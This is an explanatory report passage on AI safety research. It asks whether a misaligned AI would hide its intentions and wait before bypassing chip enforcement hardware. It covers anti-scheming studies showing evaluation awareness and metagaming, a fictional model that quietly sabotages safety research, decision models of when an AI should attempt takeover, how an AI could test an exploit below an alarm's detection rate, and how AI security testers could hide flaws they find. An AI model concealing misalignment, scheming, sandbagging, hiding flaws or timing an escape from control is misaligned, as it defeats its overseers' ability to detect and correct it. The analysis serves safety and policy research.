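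Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* sets out a more general account, the behavioural selection model, in which a motivation does well if it raises the chance that training will preserve it. The paper identifies three main kinds that do well. A fitness-seeker wants to do well in training itself, or wants something close to that, such as high reward or being chosen for deployment. A schemer wants something else, usually long-term, and does well in training as a means to it. The third kind is a mixture of smaller habits that happen to add up to good performance. All three can produce almost the same behaviour in training, so a developer can't tell from that behaviour which kind a system has.

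If developers then remove only the misaligned models they can spot, the undetected ones may remain. Redwood Research expects the remaining models to include more patient reward-seekers, schemers, and models that want above all to stay in use. It doesn't think this is inevitable, because without a race, a developer could keep some tests out of training and avoid fitting the model to them. But those tests might keep finding misalignment, leaving the developer to deploy a model it knew to be misaligned, train harder against the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors.

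Discarding the models that try to bypass the hardware and retraining them could both stop the alarm from going off, but retraining could also increase the number of patient models. Suppose, as an invented example, that out of 100 models, 60 have no wish to bypass the hardware, 30 would try at the first opportunity, and 10 would wait. If the developer catches and discards the 30, the same 10 patient models go from 10 per cent of the total to 14 per cent. If the developer instead retrains the 30, and 20 lose the wish to bypass the hardware while 10 learn to wait, there are now 20 patient models among the 100.

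The writer Scott Alexander turned the argument into a parable on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He was replying to Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who had compared AI alignment to aviation safety, in which engineers fix problems as they come up. Alexander imagines that Decker falls into Hell and becomes a slave to large, slow demons. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, so he stops trying. The demons decide their method works. They plan to make a million copies of him and each of his friends and give them all superhuman strength. When he asks whether the copies might rebel once nobody can punish them, a demon beats him for having the thought and considers the problem solved.

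The parable shows why obedience under threat is poor evidence of behaviour without the threat. It assumes, however, that the captive wants to escape, and whether an AI would want to is part of the dispute. Alexander also addresses this, comparing AI training to punishing a child for stealing biscuits. The child might come to fear biscuits, learn not to get caught, or eventually accept that stealing is wrong, and he thinks penalties in training could work in any of these ways. He argues that training which rewards success even on impossible tasks, and punishes only the cheating that people detect, favours models that cheat without getting caught. But he worries less about a single badly designed test than about the chance that training as a whole pushes models towards unintended goals.

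### What the anti-scheming study found

The most direct evidence on whether such training produces restraint or concealment comes from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the researchers measured covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read a set of principles and reason about them before acting. One principle prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and another required the model to report violations.

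Different researchers then independently built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, so that the tests wouldn't resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained. On a separate set of conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell from 31.4 per cent to 14.2 per cent. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the first fell about thirtyfold and the second by just over half, so it's unclear how far the improvement carries over to normal use.

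Part of the difference may come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed passages about being evaluated from the models' written reasoning, and less common when they inserted such passages. The anti-scheming training had also made the models more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving better because they suspected a test. OpenAI acknowledges that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from the outside as one that has learned to hide it.

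OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a follow-up by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, looked at where this awareness came from. It examined a stage of o3's training meant to improve the model's abilities through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned that it was in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

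This increase happened before any safety training, in a stage with no alignment environments. It suggests that a model can learn to recognise tests as a by-product of learning to get high rewards. It is not evidence that punishing bad behaviour teaches a model to do so. But over the same period, the model didn't get significantly better at telling real tasks from tests when asked directly, so it may only have become more inclined to consider whether it was being tested.

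The researchers also studied a broader habit, which they call metagaming, of reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the story of the task. In one environment they told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. When they reversed the rule, so that a low score would prevent deployment, this reasoning did not increase. This suggests the model's attention to oversight depended on what it stood to lose, as the argument for waiting predicts.

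Later training, including safety training, had mixed results. In a test where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty, misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent between the end of the stage and the released o3, and metagaming from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model might have learned to act honestly for good reasons, or it might have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the test that gave it a reason to underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

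None of this shows a model waiting for months. A model that takes covert actions in 13 per cent of tests, usually for little gain, is not a patient adversary. In 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin harmful scheming. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports that a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the comparison models. Metagaming was also rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT traffic.

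The results do support one step in the critics' argument. The behaviour of current models depends partly on whether they think they are being tested, and training can reduce visible misbehaviour without showing why it decreased.

### Goals that end with the task

A system benefits from waiting only if it cares about what happens later. Suppose a coding agent has to finish a calculation by midnight, the licence for its chips has expired, and its only goal is a good score on this task. A better opportunity to bypass the hardware next year would be of no use to it. If reusing the old licence seems to offer any chance of finishing on time, the agent may as well try, even if engineers will find the record in the morning.

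Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that, with most fitness-seekers, developers would probably see clear signs of some misalignment before the models became dangerous. A model that cares only about its reward for the current task has to act now or not at all, and at first it may not care whether anyone catches it afterwards. Each copy also cares only about its own reward, so one might readily report another if this earned it a reward. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fit this description fairly well. Alexander notes that they tried to hide evidence from the program that scored them but took few steps to hide it from people.

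This is a strong reply to the claim that all misaligned systems would wait, but it has limits, most obviously when the task is long. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and an episode can be much longer than one conversation. If someone tells an agent to run a business for a year and rewards it according to the final profit, the agent may gain by complying for 11 months and bypassing the hardware in the twelfth, even though its goal is task-bound.

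A model that wants to stay in use, which Redwood Research calls a deployment influence-seeker, is also harder to detect. Even if it doesn't care about the distant future, it has a reason to avoid a failed bypass if developers would withdraw it afterward. It would hide for much the same reasons as a schemer, at least until it was too powerful for anyone to withdraw.

A system's goals might also change during use. An agent that at first cares only about its current task might start to pursue a longer-term goal while working on a very ambitious task. It could then pass that goal to other copies of itself through shared memory. Redwood Research regards this kind of instability as one of the main risks from fitness-seekers. An early alarm, or the lack of one, would then be evidence about the goals a system had at the time, but not necessarily about the goals it has later.

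Task-bound systems are likely to set off frequent alarms, but they are also the systems least able to plan a long deception. Suppose engineers catch a hundred agents reusing expired licences to meet deadlines. The engineers learn that these agents will break rules to improve a score, and they may find a weakness in the device, but they don't learn whether some other model is complying because it is waiting. If they penalise the agents until the attempts stop, they may select for patient systems.

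### Telling restraint from concealment

A restrained system and one concealing its intentions behave the same way as long as both expect people to notice and punish an attempt. To tell them apart, researchers have to change that expectation or examine what causes the behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for changing a model's beliefs. Because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, the method trains it further on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that present a claim as established fact.

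They trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader, meaning whatever scores the model's work, prefers a certain style of code and that the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the style when the developer prefers it).

If the first copy uses the style 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 70 points and the model mostly follows the grader. A model that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for rewards. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed much less in a second model, which had learned to cheat less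 thoroughly.

In checkpoints of o3 saved during capability training, before any safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. Honesty followed the same pattern in a test where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, much more than the early checkpoint's did.

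The design could be adapted to enforcement hardware. One copy of a model would learn that the device reports every refused request, and another that the device keeps no record. If only the second copy attempted a bypass, the prospect of detection must have deterred the first. But a patient adversary might comply in both cases because it expected to fail, so the researchers would also need to vary whether the model believes a bypass would work. Compliance is much better evidence of restraint when the model believes it could succeed unnoticed than when it expects to fail.

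Højmark and colleagues' measure does not show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might be trying to avoid modification to protect some other goal. Only the second motive is a reason to expect a treacherous turn.

Redwood Research describes another approach, the honest test, in which developers offer a model real control over its own training in an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should accept if it trusts the offer. A schemer or an influence-seeker should refuse because accepting would expose it. An aligned model would also refuse, so the test is good at finding systems that wouldn't have waited, but a refusal doesn't distinguish a patient system from an aligned one.

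The researchers who edited o3's written reasoning could see directly that thoughts about evaluation affected its behaviour. That approach works only while a model writes down the reasoning that matters. Even then, tests can only imitate the situation that most worries the critics because, as Cotra points out, nobody can safely train or test a model in a world that really is vulnerable to it.

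## How long a rational adversary would wait

A patient adversary's chance of success grows while it prepares, but it also risks losing its opportunity each year. It can wait until it is almost sure to win if that risk is small, but if the risk is large, it may have to act while it could easily fail, and a failed attempt could warn people.

### What a waiting system can lose

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a system that does well in training while hiding a goal its developers don't share. Further training might replace that goal with another strange one. This would matter little to the developers but would be a disaster for the system, because its future self would work towards something else. The developers might also apply a new alignment technique or drop the model for a better one. Events outside training, such as a board dismissing the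 company's chief executive or an industry-wide crisis, could also threaten the system's plans. The author guesses that these events are less likely in any one year than a change of goal, but harder for the system to prevent.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the system loses its opportunity to any of these dangers. The author expects a system to weigh how fast its goal decays against how fast its chances improve, which implies a best time to act. If goals decay quickly, the first takeover attempt might come from a weaker system than people usually expect, and people might be able to defeat it.

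Competition from other AI systems is another reason to act early. Carlsmith imagines a model at a second-tier company that expects a general AI uprising in a few years. If it waits until then, it may have to compete for power with many systems that have different goals, and it could end up with a small share or nothing.

One objection to this picture is that training might leave the goal alone, since a system that hides its goal performs equally well whatever the goal is. The post's author replies that nothing then holds the goal in place either, so it could drift by accident. Another objection is that a system might learn to protect its goal by steering its own training, which is known as gradient hacking. That would remove the urgency only if the system learned to do this before it became able to attempt a takeover. A third is that the system might tolerate small changes to its goal, but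 a long series of them, each acceptable to the version that undergoes it, could lead to a goal that the original system would have rejected.

Being replaced is a loss for a model only if its successor has a different goal. In a 2023 thought experiment by Carlsmith, GPT-6 and GPT-7 can't escape from their developer but GPT-8 can. Hiding its goal helps GPT-6 only if GPT-8 will share that goal. GPT-8 could share it because GPT-6 influences how the developer trains GPT-7, which then influences GPT-8, or because similar training methods produce similar goals anyway, as Hubinger expected.

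Even a system that expects a hostile replacement may not attempt a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* tells the fictional story of CoCo-Q, a misaligned model in use at an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q finds several security holes in its data centre, but no way of using them that justifies the risk of getting caught. It never attempts a takeover, which would have served as a warning, and limits itself to subtle sabotage of safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over.

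The story is invented, but the reasoning is coherent. A short life makes an attempt attractive only if the system is reasonably likely to succeed or loses little by failing. Carlsmith gives a related example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan an escape, however short its life is.

A reader of the Forum post pointed out that a weak system could also trade with people, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values. Any of these would reveal that its values differ from its developers', even without a circumvention attempt. Other readers disagreed about how carefully such a system would weigh its options. One expected some systems to break out early and others to wait, whether or not this was sensible. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5 per cent chance of permanently disempowering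 humanity would be fairly rational. The first of these two replied that a system could predict the world well and still make bad decisions about its own future goals, because training might not have selected for skill at those decisions.

How strongly an AI would resist shutdown is also unsettled. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the leading arguments for existential risk from this problem all need substantial additional assumptions. A system indifferent to shutdown would have less reason to act early, but also less reason to hide.

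### When to use a secret exploit

Governments that stockpile secret computer exploits face a similar choice. An exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the target hasn't noticed. Using an exploit may reveal the flaw, but waiting for a better occasion gives the target time to find and fix it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this decision with six quantities.

- The stakes, s, are how much the attacker would gain from using the exploit now. The attacker knows the current stakes and how likely different future stakes are, but not when they will occur.
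- The threshold, T, is the lowest level of stakes at which the attacker uses the exploit.
- G(T) is the average gain when the attacker does use it.
- Stealth, S, is the probability that the exploit will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it.
- The discount factor, w, is the present value of one unit of gain in the next period. A value of 0.9 means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

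The value of having the exploit, V, is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

The first part covers periods when the stakes reach the threshold. The attacker collects the gain and keeps the exploit with probability S. The second part covers periods when the stakes are too low, so the attacker gains nothing and keeps the exploit with probability P. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

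Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a die. If persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the attacker does best to use the exploit on any roll of 3 or more. The probability of use is then two-thirds and the average gain is 4.5, so the exploit is worth 3/0.52, or 5.77. It would be worth 5.47 if the attacker used it on every roll, and only 2.94 if the attacker waited for a 6.

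If persistence falls to 0.1, with stealth still half of persistence, the attacker should use the exploit whatever the roll, because it will probably be useless by the next period. If persistence is 1, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. Greater stealth favours earlier use, because the attacker can probably use the exploit again. Waiting is also better when rare occasions matter far more than ordinary ones. If the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy in the example is to wait for one of the top three faces, worth 8 or more.

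Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The attack probably delayed Iran by about six months. Stuxnet relied on four previously unknown flaws, and a repair to any of them could have weakened it, so they judge its persistence low. It damaged the centrifuges in short bursts, hid the changes in speed from the control panel, and avoided detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran was worth most before it could build a nuclear weapon. The model predicts immediate use in these conditions, which is apparently what happened.

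This is weak confirmation, since Axelrod and Iliev estimated the stakes and persistence after the event. Paulson and Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that the stakes are too poorly defined to measure and that the model leaves out losses after discovery, such as diplomatic harm. In their own model, which includes these losses, the best choice is to use a weapon immediately or not at all when gains and losses stay constant or decline steadily.

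In another of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, a government seems to have acted too early. In 2010 China stopped exporting rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China lost a means of pressure that it could probably have kept for years. A capable actor with little need to hurry can evidently misjudge when to act, as titotal expects some AI systems to do.

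### Where an AI's position differs

The analogy works best for an AI that has found a flaw in enforcement hardware and is keeping it secret. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that when more people search for flaws, any one exploit is less likely to stay usable, so its owner should use it sooner. Chip makers would put the same pressure on an AI to act early if they regularly tested and repaired their devices. But the pressure may be slight. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which only about 3 to 5 per cent of known browser flaws were independently rediscovered over three years. That figure predates AI systems that can find flaws themselves.

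The positions differ in other respects. A government that loses an exploit still exists and can look for another, while an AI may lose its goals or be shut down. The government waits for an occasion when success would be worth more, whereas a misaligned AI might value success equally at any time and wait because success becomes more likely. Stealth also matters much less for a single decisive bypass than for small violations. An AI that can reuse an expired licence without anyone noticing has reason to do so early and often.

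Axelrod and Iliev find that immediate use is best when stakes are constant. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a similar result for an AI that is certain to succeed if it tries to seize control. In the model, the attempt reduces the AI's total reward by a fixed amount, and people shut down a compliant AI with a fixed probability at each step. Suppose this probability is 1 per cent and the AI discounts future rewards by 1 per cent a step. Compliance is then worth about 50 steps of reward, and permanent control about 99 before subtracting the fixed reduction. The AI should seize control immediately if that reduction is less than about 49 steps of reward, and otherwise never. Saklakov notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting made success more likely or made the reduction smaller, and the case for a patient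 adversary depends on waiting having such an effect.

### A simple model of the waiting time

The following model is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. It adds a chance of success that grows the longer the system waits. A system that acts after t years succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly its preparations improve its chances. If k is 0.5 a year, the probability is 39 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after two and 92 per cent after five. If the hazard rate h of losing the opportunity is constant, the probability that the system still has it after t years is e^(−ht).

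Success is worth 1 to the system. Losing the opportunity before acting is worth 0, and getting caught in a failed attempt costs C. If C is 0, getting caught is no worse than being replaced. The expected value of a plan to act at time t is

V(t) = e^(−ht) × [1 − e^(−kt) − C × e^(−kt)] = e^(−ht) − (1 + C) × e^(−(h + k)t).

Waiting raises this value at first and then lowers it. The best moment is where the derivative is zero:

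−h × e^(−ht) + (1 + C)(h + k) × e^(−(h + k)t) = 0.

Dividing by e^(−ht) and rearranging gives

e^(−kt) = h / [(1 + C)(h + k)].

The left-hand side is the probability that an attempt at time t fails. Taking logarithms gives the best waiting time:

t = (1/k) × ln[(1 + C)(h + k)/h].

When C is 0, the rule is that the system should wait as long as its chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the hazard takes away.

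The table shows three cases with k = 0.5, assuming that people detect every failed attempt. The warning yield is lower than the chance that an attempt fails, because the system may lose its opportunity before it tries.

| Hazard rate per year | Cost of getting caught | Waiting time | Chance that an attempt fails | Warning yield | Chance of a successful bypass | Chance of losing the opportunity first |
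|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 4.8 years | 9% | 7% | 72% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 years | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 8.0 years | 1.8% | 1.2% | 66% | 33% |

Under the formula, a system should wait for complete certainty only if h is zero or C is unlimited, so the claim that a rational adversary would wait until success was sure is, strictly speaking, too strong. But a 1.8 per cent chance of failure is low enough for the critics' purposes. Their conclusion holds in practice when the hazard rate is low compared with the speed of preparation, and it holds more firmly when the consequences of getting caught are severe.

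Time pressure also has a limited effect on warnings. Even when C is 0, the warning yield from one rational system never exceeds about 37 per cent, however high the hazard rate. A system under extreme pressure plans to act almost immediately, and an attempt that early almost always fails, but the system usually loses its opportunity before it can make one.

A system is under even less pressure to act early if its successors will be similar. Suppose developers replace a system every two years on average, a hazard rate of 0.5, but each successor inherits the old system's preparations and is 90 per cent as valuable to the old system's goals as the old system would have been. The effective hazard rate is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.05. With no penalty for getting caught, the best waiting time rises from 1.4 years to 4.8. Frequent replacement creates urgency only if the new models have different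 goals or have to start preparing again. Redwood Research doubts that an early misaligned system could count on its successors. Their goals might differ, it can't negotiate with a model that doesn't yet exist, and it would have to align the successor in secret, when its own developers had failed to align it while working openly.

Overconfidence raises the warning yield because the system acts sooner. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.05, there is no penalty, and the system thinks its preparations improve its chances twice as quickly as they do. It acts after 3 years instead of 4.8, and the warning yield rises from 7 per cent to about 19 per cent. Even with a high penalty of 4, the same mistake raises the yield from 1.2 per cent to about 8 per cent.

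### Penalties buy time but cost warnings

Raising the penalty C from 0 to 4 delays the attempt by about 3.2 years and cuts the warning yield by more than four-fifths. The chance of a successful bypass falls much less, from 72 to 66 per cent, because the penalty mostly makes the system prepare more thoroughly. A harsh response therefore delays attempts, in addition to deterring those most likely to fail, as noted earlier. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (Graber, 2026) finds a similar deterrent effect in a model of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, where a higher perceived risk makes the conditions for an attack harder to meet.

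The value of the extra 3.2 years depends on what people do with them. The model already counts the added chance that developers will replace the system, but it assumes a constant hazard rate. Suppose safety research raises the true rate to 0.2 without the system noticing. The system still plans to wait 8 years, but it now has only a 20 per cent chance of keeping its opportunity that long, so its overall chance of success falls from 66 to about 20 per cent. If research makes no progress and the system's successors have the same goal, the delay mainly postpones the bypass.

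Raising the hazard rate works better than raising the penalty in this model. With no penalty, raising the hazard rate from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the chance of a successful bypass from 72 to 25 per cent and increases the warning yield from 7 to 25 per cent. Developers could raise the hazard rate by replacing models more often and changing the training data and methods enough that the new models don't inherit the old goals. The danger remains if the replacements are also misaligned.

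Combining a high hazard rate with a high penalty gives the fewest successful attempts, at least at first. With h at 0.5 and C at 4, the system plans to wait 4.6 years and has a 90 per cent chance of losing its opportunity before then. It succeeds 9 per cent of the time and gives a warning 1 per cent of the time. The rarity of attempts is a good sign if developers fix the underlying problem before they train the next model. If they keep producing misaligned models that start again from nothing, one will eventually make an attempt. That first attempt will have a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent without the penalty.

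Penalties therefore make sense when people are likely to use the delay well, and warnings matter more when developers would otherwise repeat the same mistake. Another disadvantage of retraining after each failed attempt, discussed earlier, is that it may select for patient systems.

### When hardware limits the chance of success

In the model so far, an AI that prepares for long enough becomes almost certain to succeed. Good enforcement hardware might prevent this. For example, requiring signatures from several independent people might leave a substantial chance of failure however long the AI prepares. If m is the upper limit on the AI's chance of success, its chance at time t is m × (1 − e^(−kt)).

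An attempt is worth making only if the expected gain from success is greater than the expected loss from failure. If p is the chance of success and C is the loss from failure divided by the gain from success, this requires p > C × (1 − p), or p > C/(1 + C). The system therefore never acts if m, the highest value p can reach, is at or below C/(1 + C). When failure would lose the system four times what success would gain, this limit is 80 per cent. Hardware that is far from perfect can therefore deter such a system permanently. In that case, there are no alarms because enforcement is working.

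A cap can also make the alarm more useful. With a hazard rate of 0.05 and no penalty, a cap of 50 per cent leaves the best waiting time at 4.8 years but raises the chance that the attempt fails from 9 to about 55 per cent. The warning yield rises from 7 to about 43 per cent, and the chance of a successful bypass halves to 36 per cent. The system acts despite the poor odds because failure carries no added penalty and waiting longer would barely improve its chances.

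With a penalty of 4 and the attack's chance of success capped at 90 per cent, the system waits about 9.2 years. The warning yield is about 7 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent when there is no cap. Lowering the cap further produces more warnings until it reaches 80 per cent, when they stop because the system no longer attempts an attack. Against a rational adversary, hardware that remains risky to attack therefore either prevents the attempt or gives more warning than hardware that a well-prepared attack can always beat.

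These results depend on the system's own estimates of m and C. If it wrongly thinks it can exceed the cap, it may attempt a bypass that it should have avoided, giving people a warning they usually wouldn't get with this hardware.

### Paying for a warning

Developers could also reward a system for revealing itself. Redwood Research proposes offering to compensate early misaligned systems if they demonstrate their misalignment, stop sabotaging research and report the security holes they know about. The developer would donate money to a foundation set up to promote the system's interests, and the foundation could spend it on any harmless purpose.

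The waiting model gives a rough estimate of how large an offer a system would need in exchange for disclosure. The system should accept if the offer is worth more to it than its best plan for a bypass. With a hazard rate of 0.05 and no penalty, that plan is worth 72 per cent as much as a bypass that is certain to succeed, so the offer would have to be enormous. A penalty of 4 lowers this to 61 per cent, while a hazard rate of 0.5 with no penalty lowers it to 25 per cent. Time pressure therefore greatly reduces the offer needed, even when it doesn't cause an attempt.

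Redwood Research mainly considers systems with at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such a system should accept an offer worth slightly more than 1 per cent of what it would gain by succeeding. CoCo-Q might have accepted such an offer. It would never have tripped an alarm, so a deal could have revealed a danger that enforcement alone would have missed.

The system also has to trust the offer. If it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that people will keep their promise, the payment has to be twice as large. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete in the near term, which avoids relying on people's long-term promises. A model that isn't scheming might also falsely confess, so Redwood Research suggests paying only if the system is really scheming and able to help.

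### Old chips and growing abilities

The hazard rate represents the loss of an opportunity as random, but a system may be able to foresee some losses. If developers plan to switch off the last chips without enforcement hardware in three years, an AI that needs those chips has a deadline. With a hazard rate of 0.05 and no penalty, it would act at year 3 instead of year 4.8, and the warning yield would rise from 7 to 19 per cent. With a penalty of 4, it wouldn't act at all, because its chance of success doesn't pass the required 80 per cent until about year 3.2. A four-year deadline would be too late to prevent an attempt but would give an 11 per cent chance of warning.

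Growing AI abilities work against such deadlines. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause AI development while their computing power continues to grow. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly with the frozen frontier. After 24 months, it would need only 5.74 months because it would have more computing power to cheat with. Gan describes these numbers as a scenario, not an estimate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly expects deterrence between states to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will probably keep improving.

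Enforcement hardware would change part of Gan's calculation. If every new chip had it, the stock of chips without it would stop growing and eventually shrink. But better algorithms could make the remaining chips more useful. Suppose half of them disappear every three years, while the computing power needed to run a given AI system halves every year. After three years, half the chips remain and each copy needs one-eighth as much computing power, so the old chips can run four times as many copies. This bypass route narrows only if the chips disappear faster than the computing power needed per copy falls.

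The result changes if the AI has to compete with defenders who use the new chips. Suppose the old and new stocks start out equal, nobody scraps an old chip, and the new stock doubles every six months, the growth rate Gan assumes for computing power. After four years the old chips make up less than 0.5 per cent of the total. Better algorithms help both sides, so they don't restore the AI's share.

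Retiring old chips is therefore likely to close the route first for projects that need a large share of the world's computing power, such as training a system to rival the leading ones. For an AI that only needs somewhere to run a copy of itself, growing abilities could keep the route open long after the chips are obsolete. Even for the more demanding projects, a system could be ready to act before the route closes, because the 4.8-year wait in the case without a penalty falls within Petrie and Aarne's range of 3.7 to 7.9 years for displacing the old chips.

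## Whether a bypass can be prepared without leaving traces

In the waiting model, a system's chance of success grows every year and nobody notices its preparations. If preparing requires visible actions, each extra year gives people more chances to catch the system, and waiting becomes much less attractive.

### Why certainty usually needs a test

Suppose the agent in the data centre has studied the design of a guarantee processor and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it has found a real flaw in the licence check. It is still unsure about things the design documents don't cover, such as whether the factory corrected the flaw in a later batch or whether the operator has added a sensor. The agent could find out by trying to exploit the flaw on a real chip, but that would itself be a circumvention attempt.

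Let success be worth 1 and getting caught cost 4, as in the earlier cases with a penalty. A full attempt is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4, or −1, so the agent leaves the chip alone. A small test may be more attractive. If the flaw is real, assume that the test works unnoticed and the agent goes on to succeed. If the flaw isn't real, the test fails and people notice it with probability d. The test is worth

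0.6 − 0.4 × d × 4 = 0.6 − 1.6d.

This agent gains from testing only if d, the chance that the alarm catches a failed test, is below 37.5 per cent. An alarm that catches two in five failed tests is enough to stop the agent from testing, and it never acts without a test. If the alarm is weaker, the agent tests, but the chance of a warning is only 0.4 × d, or at most 15 per cent.

The result depends on how much doubt remains after study. An agent that could reach 90 per cent confidence just by reading and calculating would go ahead even without a test.

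### What a system can learn without touching the device

An AI with the full design of a guarantee processor can easily study its digital logic in private by simulating the circuits, just as it can run its own copy of a proof checker. Physical defences are harder to simulate because they depend on the exact shape of an enclosure and the behaviour of its sensors. An AI would need measurements from real devices to know whether its simulation was accurate.

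Designers disagree about how much to publish. Petrie and Aarne note that the makers of the best commercial enclosures reveal little about how they resist tampering. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion report on treaties, prefer to publish even the procedures for overseeing production. They argue that the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know the procedures anyway, so secrecy would mostly hinder independent critics. But a misaligned AI, unlike those states, might learn a lot from the published version that it couldn't otherwise obtain.

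An AI might also be allowed to test real devices, which is the most serious exception to the claim that it must run a risky test to be certain a bypass works. Aarne and Petrie want security researchers to receive randomly selected devices to attack, and authorised teams to be rewarded for breaking into the production process. Those researchers will probably use AI models. A model could run hundreds of tests, find a flaw and leave it out of its report, and the records would show only the work it was told to do.

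Developers could give the same devices to several teams using different models, so that one model might report a flaw that another had hidden. They could also plant flaws and check whether a model reports them, although a model that recognised a planted flaw could report it and stay silent about a real one. Even a model that hid a flaw would know only how the device behaves in a laboratory, and would have to guess about the cameras, guards and technicians at a particular data centre.

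### Tampering with the device

A physical attack means reaching the chip inside its enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne describe several kinds of enclosure that could reveal this.

A tamper-evident enclosure might use seals that show damage and cameras that run day and night, as in the monitoring of nuclear materials. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts without waiting for an inspection. A fine conductor winds through its walls, and a circuit constantly measures its electrical properties, so a drill that cuts the conductor changes the reading. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and rapid changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power.

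When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device can respond in three ways.

- It can erase its secret keys, which Tegmark and Omohundro call zeroisation. Without the keys, the chip can't decrypt protected data or sign messages that other devices will trust.
- It can disable itself permanently, for example by discharging capacitors through the chip. Erasing keys protects secrets, but an attacker who only wants computing power might still be able to use a chip without its keys.
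- It can alert other devices. Tegmark and Omohundro want a precise contract that sets out when a device should warn the wider network and when it should delete data.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip should also send a regular "all OK" signal and that staff should investigate any chip that stops. An attacker who destroys the alarm then alerts staff by stopping the signal, unless the attacker can fake it.

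In another design, the chip derives its key from physical features of the enclosure, such as the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall. Opening the enclosure changes those features, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This design needs no battery, but the chip may take seconds to produce the key, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

Tegmark and Omohundro warn that attackers could use destructive responses for denial of service, which means stopping a system from working instead of taking it over. An AI that could trigger the sensors on thousands of chips could shut down a data centre without getting past any enclosure. Frequent false alarms might also lead operators to make the sensors less sensitive. A device could send an alert first and destroy itself only on stronger evidence, but this would give a real attacker more time.

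Researchers have published successful attacks on several kinds of trusted hardware. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the top rating for physical security under FIPS 140, an American certification standard, and knew of no public break of any of them. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures.

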